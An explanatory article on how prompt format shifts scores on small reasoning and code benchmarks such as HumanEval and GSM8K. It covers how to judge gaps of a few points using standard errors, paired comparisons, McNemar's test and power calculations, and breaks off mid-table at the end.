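# How much prompt format changes scores on small reasoning and code benchmarks, and how to read gaps of a few percentage points

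## How a benchmark score is produced and where the prompt enters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in reply to a written input called the prompt. They usually report the percentage of questions each model got right. This score depends partly on the prompt format, which is everything in the prompt except the content of the task, such as its layout, its fixed instructions and the form in which the model has to answer. Changing only the format can raise or lower a model's score on the same questions by several percentage points. Gaps between competing models are often no larger than that, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists nonstandard prompting among the things that make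 comparisons between models unreliable.

### One coding problem from prompt to score

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote them by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because models train on much of the public code on GitHub, which already contains solutions to many existing exercises. Each record holds an identifier, the prompt text, a reference solution, the tests and the name of the function to run, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval*. The model receives only the prompt text, which consists of a signature (the line of code that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (a comment in ordinary English on what the function should do).

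Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, part of a public collection of evaluation code from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows one of the problems in full. The function, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. In the docstring's two examples, it should return False for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 with a threshold of 0.5, and True for a longer list that contains 2.8 and 3.0 with a threshold of 0.3.

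The prompt format enters at this step. Inspect Evals puts an instruction before the problem that tells the model to read the signature and docstring and implement the function. The instruction includes the sentence "Your response should only contain the code for this function." The 2021 prompts had no such instruction. Chen and colleagues were testing Codex, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, so they gave it the opening of a program and cut off the output when it started something new, such as another function. A chat model replies to a message instead, and it may put an explanation before the code or a usage example after it.

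A program therefore has to find the code in the reply before the code can run, a step called answer extraction. EvalScope, another evaluation tool, takes the code from a Markdown code block (text between two fence marks) if the reply contains one. If the extraction program misses a correct function, the function is scored as wrong.

The extracted function then runs against the hidden tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps unchecked code away from the rest of the computer. Suppose the model wrote a function that compares each number only with its neighbour in the list. It would get both docstring examples right. But given 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.3, it would wrongly return False because it never compares the first and last numbers, which are 0.1 apart. Failing one test fails the whole problem. The benchmark score is the number of problems passed divided by 164.

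How reliable a pass is depends on the tests. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per problem, and Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that these let many faulty programs through. Their stricter version, HumanEval+, keeps the 164 problems but averages 764.1 tests for each. Across 26 models, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on HumanEval+. HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same model and prompt.

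### A word problem scored on its final number

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, needs no sandbox. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Mrs. Lim gets 68 gallons of milk one morning, 82 that evening and 18 fewer the next morning than on the first. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 each. In the solution, she gets 50 gallons on the second morning, for a total of 200, and sells 176 of them for $616.

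A common prompt puts eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, before the question. The scoring program then compares only the last number in the reply with the answer key, which is 616 here. A reply that reaches 616 through wrong reasoning gets full marks, while one that gives 616 and then mentions the 176 gallons gets none. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which reran a well-known GSM8K variant on newer models, used this prompt and scoring method.

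### pass@1, pass@k and temperature

For code, the usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems whose first generated solution passes all tests. Some papers instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k solutions passes, which can be much higher. In 2021 Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Generating exactly k solutions and checking whether one passes gives an unsteady estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore generated a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c solutions that passed, and computed for each problem

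pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k solutions that contain no passing one. The benchmark score is the average over the problems.

If a problem has n = 5 generated solutions, of which c = 2 pass, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share that passed. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 5 the result is 1, since the full set of five includes a success. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which skips the counting, gives 0.64 for k = 2. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives results that are too low on average.

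Solutions to the same problem differ because a model generates text partly at random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before the program picks one. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.2 to about 88% and 12%. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The best temperature depends on the measure. For one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety among the attempts helps.

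Many format studies use greedy decoding so that only the format varies, but this is often impossible with recent models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* had to run many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, at temperature 1. The interface to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rejects any explicit temperature (*SPRING-5*, 2026), so each score for them is one of many that the same test could produce. When *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) collected five programs per HumanEval+ problem without giving the models a code interpreter, no OpenAI model produced five identical programs on more than 16 of the 164 problems.

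### What one question is worth

The fewer the questions, the more each one moves the score.

| Benchmark | Questions | One question is worth | A 3-point gap equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 164 | 0.61 points | 5 questions |
| MBPP, test set | 500 | 0.20 points | 15 questions |
| GSM8K, test set | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 40 questions |
| AIME, one year's two papers | 30 | 3.33 points | less than 1 question |

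A point here means one percentage point of accuracy or pass rate. MBPP is a second set of basic Python problems, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected from crowdworkers in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. It has 974 problems, including a test set of 500, and a hand-checked subset of 426. An MBPP score therefore means little unless the reader knows which problems were used. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024); the GSM8K paper gives only the approximate figure of a thousand. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students.

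On HumanEval, a 3-point gap between two prompt formats is a net difference of five problems. Chance alone could produce that gap for a model that solves about half the problems, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) puts the standard error of a single score at 4 points for such a model. Running every problem ten times produces 1,640 replies worth 0.06 points each, which allows finer differences in score, but the benchmark still contains only 164 different problems.

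### Four kinds of prompt change

Studies of "prompt format" vary quite different things under that name, and not all of them leave the task as it was.

Layout changes rearrange the words of a prompt but keep them the same. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, gave GPT-4o the HumanEval problems in their original form and again as JSON, Markdown and YAML, three common formats for structured text, with the same signature and description each time. The meaning stays the same or nearly the same. Austin and colleagues point out that the original docstrings vary in the number and style of their examples, and sorting these into labelled fields makes them more uniform.

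Changes to wording and detail are riskier. Thureck and colleagues also had a Mistral AI model rewrite the docstrings, and they class the result as semantically identical to the original, but a rewrite can easily add or lose a condition. Liu and colleagues found many HumanEval docstrings too vague to settle what the function should do, for instance whether it has to handle negative numbers. Adding a sentence that settles such a question gives the model new information. When Austin and colleagues edited unclear MBPP problems and tidied odd function signatures, the success rate on the 100 problems that appear in both versions rose from 63% to 79%. Much of that gain probably comes from a clearer task, so it is a poor guide to the effect of format alone.

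A third kind of change is to the required form of the answer. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked for the same HumanEval+ solutions as free-form code, as a JSON object containing the code, or between XML tags. The problem stays the same, but the model has to write its answer differently, and the extraction program has to find the code in a different format. Requiring only the final answer is a bigger change because it leaves the model no room for intermediate steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to state GSM8K answers directly, its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% with written-out solutions. Those figures come from a change in training, so they do not carry over to a prompt that says "answer only", but such a prompt also leaves out the written steps.

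Finally, a prompt can include added instructions, such as to reason step by step, follow worked examples or act as an expert. Jadhav and colleagues compared prompts with no persona, a generic developer persona and a senior Python developer persona with 15 years' experience. They also added appeals to urgency, up to a production outage with the developer's job at stake. These personas and appeals don't change what counts as a correct function. Worked examples, however, demonstrate a method and usually the expected answer form. The same instruction can also appear in different parts of the prompt for different models. Jadhav and colleagues put the persona in the system message, a separate part of the prompt for standing instructions, but o3-mini didn't accept system messages, so they put it in the question instead.

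### How close current models are to the ceiling

A format can raise a score only if the model still gets some questions wrong, and the best models get almost none wrong on these benchmarks. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists a top HumanEval score of about 99% in 2026. On GSM8K it lists GPT-5 at 99.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 98.6%, and both now have stronger successors. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest attainable. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread of five questions.

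Competition sets have stayed difficult for somewhat longer. In Epoch AI's analysis, GPT-5 scored 78% on the 15 problems in the harder half of one student tournament and solved 14 of them at least once. The AI Index already lists AIME among the tests on which models have reached or approached the human baseline.

Even a model that solves every problem correctly may score below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors; Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* cites an error rate of up to 5%. After corrections to the benchmark, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest in the lab's comparison to second place. Near the top of the scale, differences of a point or two may reflect errors in the key more than the model or its prompt.

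Scores close to 100% are awkward for a study of prompt format. A model at 99% on HumanEval fails one or two problems, so even the best format could raise its score by little more than a point, while a bad one could lower it a lot. GPT-4o, at about 90% in 2024, failed about 16 problems. Older and smaller models have room to move in both directions, and many of them still allow temperature 0. Publication delay is another reason studies report on older models. Thureck and colleagues chose GPT-4o as OpenAI's flagship based on web pages they consulted in July 2025, and their paper appeared in August 2026.

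A high score can still hide variation between attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 solved 159 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems at least once in five attempts, but only 145 of them every time. It solved the other 14 on some attempts and failed them on others, even though the prompt stayed the same.

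## How far a score moves by chance alone

GPT-5.4's score on HumanEval+ varies between attempts because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. This variation is called prediction noise. A score also depends on which questions are in the benchmark, and the variation from that is called data noise. Chen and colleagues could have written another 164 exercises of the same kind, and any model would have done slightly better or worse on those. A gap between two prompt formats is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than chance would easily produce.

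### Data noise and prediction noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar ones. For each question i the model has some probability pᵢ of answering correctly. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, then splits the variance of a single result (its average squared distance from the mean) into two parts:

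total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Data noise comes from the variance of pᵢ, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. Prediction noise comes from the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much the model's results on the same question vary between runs. Dividing either quantity by the number of questions N and taking the square root gives the standard error from that source, which is the typical size of the chance error it adds to the score.

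GPT-5.4, for example, solved 145 of the 164 problems in all five attempts, 14 in some of them and 5 in none. Suppose it solves each of the 14 half the time and its results on the others never change. Its average score is then 152 out of 164, or 92.7%. Chance on the 14 problems gives a prediction noise of 1.1 points. The data noise is 1.7 points, because another set of 164 problems might contain more or fewer that are hard for the model. Both figures are standard errors, so their squares add, and the total is √(1.1² + 1.7²), or about 2.0 points.

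Someone who cares only about these exact questions can ignore data noise. Wang's example is a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner only has to master those questions. But most people who run HumanEval want to know how well a model writes short Python functions in general, so both kinds of noise matter. Rerunning the same 164 problems cannot measure the data noise. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they include only the variation between runs.

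Wang also counts the choice of prompt format as a possible source of prediction noise, since testers pick one of many reasonable formats. A comparison of formats has to separate the effect of that choice from the variation between runs of the same prompt.

### The standard error of one score

With one answer per question, a short formula gives the total noise without separating its parts. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model's accuracy is p, a result is 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore

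p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over N independent questions divides this by N, and the square root is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution (a bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If testers drew many benchmarks from the same pool of questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the model's true accuracy.

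| Questions | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval at 50% | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | 9.1 points | 32.1–67.9% | 5.5 points | 79.3–100.7% |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 3.9 points | 42.3–57.7% | 2.3 points | 85.4–94.6% |
| 500 (MBPP, test set) | 2.2 points | 45.6–54.4% | 1.3 points | 87.4–92.6% |
| 1,319 (GSM8K, test set) | 1.4 points | 47.3–52.7% | 0.8 points | 88.4–91.6% |

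Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Uncertainty is greatest for scores near 50% and shrinks toward 0% or 100%, but even at 90%, the 95% confidence interval for a HumanEval score is more than nine points wide. These figures apply to a single score. When two formats are tested on the same questions, both scores are affected by how hard those questions happen to be, so a paired comparison can detect smaller differences.

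The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller checked this for MGSM, a benchmark with 2,500 questions but only 250 different problems, each in several languages. A model that fails a problem in French often fails it in German too. On results from Anthropic models, the formula for independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while a formula that grouped the versions of each problem gave 1.62. Reworded copies of a problem likewise add less information than new problems.

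### Several answers per question

Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by K, but leaves the data variance unchanged because the questions are the same.

Miller works through a case in which the probabilities pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the benchmark has as many easy questions as hard ones. The average of pᵢ² is then 1/3 and the average of pᵢ is 1/2. This gives a data variance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and a prediction variance of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which add up to 1/4. With K answers per question, the total variance falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its original size. Two answers cut it by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. For a benchmark of 164 questions, the standard errors in points are:

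| Answers per question | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| unlimited | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The first few repeats bring most of the benefit. Real benchmarks probably gain somewhat less from repeats than this one. Wang compared many models question by question and found that a model's probability of answering a given question correctly tends to be close to 0 or 1. The curve Wang fitted to these probabilities implies that data noise and prediction noise each account for half the variance of a score. In that case, unlimited repeats would reduce the 3.9 points only to 2.8.

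When a model answers each question K times, Miller advises averaging the K results for each question first, then computing the standard error from the N averages. For ten answers to each of 164 problems, the simple formula with N = 1,640 would give a standard error of 1.2 points at 50% accuracy. In Miller's example, the correct figure is 2.5 points, about twice as large.

Estimating the prediction noise also works better question by question. Wang computes the variance of the answers to each question and averages it over all the questions. Running the benchmark five times and measuring the spread of the overall scores is less reliable because it uses only five numbers. In a simulation with 100 coin-toss questions and five runs, the estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

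### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of prediction noise, unless the study is about the model's behaviour at that temperature.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probabilities of answering correctly are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that probability was above one half, and always wrong if it was below. This removes the prediction variance but raises the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, because the probability for every question is now 0 or 1. The total variance for a single answer is 1/4 at either temperature, but repeated answers can remove up to two thirds of it at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0.

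Temperature can also change the average score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, its average accuracy is 66.7% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it is 75%, because its chance is above one half on three quarters of the questions.

Wang found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what short Python functions do. In comparisons between models, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but total noise stayed about the same.

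Temperature 0 can also misrepresent how much a prompt format helps. In the true-or-false example, raising the probability of a correct answer from 49% to 51% adds a whole question to the score, while raising it from 55% to 95% adds nothing. Longer answers are more complicated because the model makes a choice at every token, but a tiny change can still decide whether the answer is correct.

For multiple-choice questions, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct answer from the model, which removes prediction noise without changing the temperature. This works only when the model answers in its first token, so it can't be used for code or written-out solutions.

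### Repeated runs with nothing changed

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each test set-up 30 times. It compared ten reasoning strategies on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, and separately compared 12 models with a plain prompt. The six tasks had between 50 and 109 questions each and included 100 HumanEval problems. The temperature was 0.7 for all but one of them.

Single runs often gave misleading results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of comparisons between single runs and tied or lost in the other 23%. The best model outscored its nearest rival in 88% of such comparisons. The standard deviation between runs was at least 4 points for ten combinations of model and benchmark and nine of strategy and benchmark. Test sets of this size would be expected to produce about that much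 variation, since 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer, would give a standard deviation of 5 points.

Averaging over more runs narrowed the intervals, as the theory predicts. With three runs, the typical 95% interval for an average score was about 5 points wide. With 30 runs, it was 1.7 points for the strategies and 1.85 for the models. These intervals leave out data noise because every run used the same questions. A fresh set of 100 questions could move the averages by considerably more.

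Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised GPT-4.1 Nano's average score with plain prompting from 10.6% to 31.3%, but did not narrow the interval around it. A change in format can therefore raise a score substantially without making it more stable.

Potatmitis and colleagues also tested whether greedy decoding would remove the variation, running three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Two of the nine combinations always scored 100% or always 0%, so they couldn't show whether temperature affects the variation. In the other seven, the middle half of the scores was spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. However, the test covered only GPT-4.1 Nano, and all three strategies call the model many times for each question. A small difference in an early call can change the later ones, and a strategy may also make random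 choices of its own. The result therefore doesn't show how much scores would vary with a single HumanEval prompt.

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) includes a larger experiment at temperature 0, as a by-product of testing a system that gives a coding agent feedback after a failed attempt. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line. The benchmark has 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. Because the feedback came only after a failure, it could not affect first attempts, so the first attempts with and without it were repeats of the same test.

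Between two runs of MiniMax M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail on the first attempt. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall first-attempt pass rates, 18.0% and 16.4%, differed by only 1.6 points. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) changed.

These rates are probably much too high for HumanEval. They come from projects whose tasks build on one another, and an agent that fails a task twice has to skip all the later ones. In one project the agent passed seven tasks on the first attempt in one run and none in the other. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to servers that started at different speeds, commands that timed out and files that appeared in a different order, rather than to the model's sampling. HumanEval problems involve none of these, except perhaps a time limit on the tests.

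### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Even a single prompt with no tools can produce different replies at temperature 0. The rule for choosing a token is fixed, but the probabilities can vary slightly. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

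Rounding errors usually don't change which token the model picks, because one token is clearly ahead. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ too. This has more chances to happen in longer replies.

Mixture-of-experts models also send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A tiny change can send a token to a different sub-network, and in some systems the other requests in the batch can affect the routing too. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that batching, the provider's infrastructure and this routing may have caused the variation they saw, but they tested none of them. They also cite Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), who found that even temperature 0 with a fixed random seed did not always reproduce a result.

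Anyone comparing two formats can measure run-to-run variation by running one of them twice. If the number of problems solved changes by three with the same prompt, a three-problem gain from a new format is weak evidence that the new format is better.

### When a model gets 30 out of 30

In the table of standard errors, the 95% interval for a model with 27 correct answers out of 30 runs up to 100.7%, which is impossible. At 30 out of 30, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Yet a model that gets 95% of such questions right in the long run would answer all 30 correctly about one time in five.

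*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in intervals calculated from real results on one of the 2025 AIME papers, which has 15 problems. Under the Central Limit Theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few questions, or with accuracy close to 0% or 100%, the true distribution is lopsided. The standard error is also unreliable in such cases, because it is calculated from the same few results.

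The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, largely avoids this. It contains every accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, but it calculates the standard error from θ instead of the score. For a perfect score, the lower limit is the θ at which

1 − θ = 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / N)

Squaring both sides and solving gives θ = N / (N + 1.96²). For N = 30 this is 30 / 33.84, or about 89%. A model with that accuracy has a standard error of 5.8 points on 30 questions, so a perfect score is 1.96 standard errors above its accuracy. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 is therefore 89% to 100%. For 27 out of 30 it is 74.4% to 96.5%, so the upper end no longer exceeds 100%.

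Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

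They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, updates on the results, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. For 30 out of 30, its interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. The simulation gave the Bayesian interval some advantage because the simulated accuracies matched its starting assumption. In further tests with models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, it still generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the usual interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is wider than necessary.

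Miller recommends the ordinary standard error only for benchmarks with "a large number of questions", and applies it to HumanEval in an invented example. Wang accepts the normal approximation above 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't set a threshold because the number of questions needed depends on the case.

On HumanEval, the choice of method matters little at a score of 90%, where the usual interval is 85.4–94.6% and Wilson's is 84.5–93.7%. It matters more for a model that solves 162 of the 164 problems, where the usual interval is 97.1–100.5% and Wilson's is 95.7–99.7%. The usual interval extends past 100% because two failures are too few for its approximation to work well. Current models often score in this range, and the Wilson interval is no harder to compute, so it is the better default for a single run.

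It doesn't work directly for averages over several runs, because it needs one right-or-wrong result per question. With many questions, Miller's method of first averaging the results for each question is adequate. For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian model for grouped results, such as several questions about one text. In their simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method that stayed close to the intended 95% at every size. Repeated answers to the same problem also form such groups, so a similar model should suit a 30-question AIME set run ten times.

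## Testing two formats on the same questions

Suppose a model solves 140 of the 164 HumanEval problems with an old prompt format and 145 with a new one. The scores are 85.4% and 88.4%, with standard errors of 2.8 and 2.5 points, so their 95% intervals overlap widely. But the overlap makes the gap look more uncertain than it is, because both formats were tested on the same problems. If these 164 happen to be easier than most problems of their kind, both scores are too high by a similar amount and the gap hardly changes. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two formats' results on each problem.

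### The variance of a difference

Let A be the result on a question with the new format and B the result with the old one, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how strongly the two results rise and fall together from question to question. If testers gave each format its own set of questions, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add. The standard error of the 3-point gap would then be √(2.8² + 2.5²), or 3.7 points, and its 95% interval would run from −4.2 to 10.3 points.

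On shared questions the covariance is usually positive, since a model tends to solve the same problems with either format. For right-or-wrong results there is an easy way to include it. A − B is zero wherever the formats agree, so only the flips matter, which are the questions answered correctly with one format and wrongly with the other. If the new format gains g questions and loses l out of N, then

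Var(A − B) = (g + l)/N − ((g − l)/N)²

Dividing the variance of the per-question differences by N and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap. If the new format gained 10 HumanEval problems and lost 5, the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 7.7 points. This interval still includes zero, but it is more than a third narrower than the unpaired one.

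*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) used real results from five open models to compare every pair of models on four benchmarks. In the median comparison, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test to detect the same gap.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, converts the flips into a probability. If two formats are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that this many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed flips, in either direction. For n flips, of which k went in the more common direction, the exact form of the test gives

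p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. That threshold is meant for comparing one pair of formats chosen in advance, so a search through many formats needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

The new format's lead of five problems could have come about in several ways:

| Problems gained | Problems lost | Exact p | Approximate p |
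|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The gap is 3 points in every row, but the strength of the evidence differs. Five gains and no losses is moderately strong evidence for the new format, since 5 coin tosses would all land the same way only 2 × 1/32, or about 6%, of the time. A split of 12 to 7 is weak evidence, since 19 coin tosses would be at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

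The approximate p-values come from a common shortcut, which divides g − l by √(g + l) and looks up the result on a bell curve. With only five flips, the curve fits poorly, and the result is significant by the shortcut but not by the exact test. The exact test is slightly conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, it detected real differences a median of 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the shortcut. Near the significance threshold, the choice of test can change the conclusion even on a large benchmark. Two models 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had a p-value of 0.049 by the shortcut and 0.054 by the exact test.

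The exact test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 0.05 level. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a benchmark of 60 tasks therefore cannot establish a gap below 10 points. On HumanEval, six problems are 3.7 points, so a 3-point gap between single runs cannot be significant by this test. On a 30-question AIME set, the minimum is 20 points.

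### Flips behind a published gap

Real gaps also come from varying numbers of flips. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), a study of systems in which a second model takes another pass at a question, gives flip counts for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A gap of 4.5 points came from 16 flips one way and 7 the other (p = 0.095), and a gap of 3.0 points came from 10 and 4 (p = 0.18).

Two scores can also be equal even when many answers flip between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In 145 of them, both versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

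Some answers flip between right and wrong even when the prompt stays the same. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), sending the same requests to a model in a different order flipped 0.4 to 1.4% of results on HumanEval, 1.3 to 1.6% on GSM8K and about 6% on MATH-500. On MATH-500 that is about 30 questions, which by chance alone would typically leave the two scores about one percentage point apart. These flips disappeared when the software did its arithmetic in the same order for every batch of requests.

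*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested several models with an unchanged prompt. In one group of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second. Seven verdicts changed between the runs, although the total fell by only one.

A reader who sees only two averages cannot run McNemar's test or calculate the paired standard error. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error, and the correlation between the two sets of results. For right-or-wrong scores, flip counts would serve the same purpose in less space.

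### What HumanEval can detect

Wang calculated how large a difference between two typical models has to be on HumanEval to reach p < 0.05, assuming that they solve about half the problems:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
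| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the required difference from 11 points to 8, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise, so using only one leaves a large source of error.

Wang found that on many benchmarks, when two models have similar accuracy p, the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's results. The 4-point standard error for a paired comparison is an example. An unpaired comparison has about twice the paired variance, which fits Kotawala's finding that pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed.

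The rule follows from a simple model of the answers. If two models have the same chance u of solving a question and answer it independently, the probability that only one succeeds is 2u(1 − u). Wang fitted a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution to these chances, where p is the accuracy, and averaging 2u(1 − u) over that distribution gives p(1 − p). The rule therefore predicts that about 25% of questions will flip at an accuracy of 50%, and 9% at an accuracy of 90%. It works less well for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions.

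If a model is more consistent than the curve implies, switching between two prompts should change the result on fewer questions than the rule predicts. For example, GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 14 problems across five attempts at HumanEval+. If it solves each of these half the time, two runs with the same prompt would differ on seven problems on average, or 4.3%, whereas the rule predicts 6.8%. A difference of 3.2 points would then be significant by the approximate test, compared with 4.0 under the rule.

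But changing the prompt can also flip as many questions as changing the model. The odds ratios Jadhav and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini imply that about one in six HumanEval+ problems flipped between right and wrong when the prompt changed, roughly the share the rule predicts for two different models.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A test can easily miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it will find a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If a share f of the questions flips and the true gap is δ, the number of questions required is approximately

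N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 10% of questions flip, detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × (0.1 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 860 questions. Halving the gap to 1.5 points would take about four times as many. The same formula, solved for δ, gives the smallest gap that a benchmark of fixed size can detect with 80% power:

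| Questions that flip | Needed to detect 3 points | Detectable with 164 | Detectable with 500 | Detectable with 1,319 |
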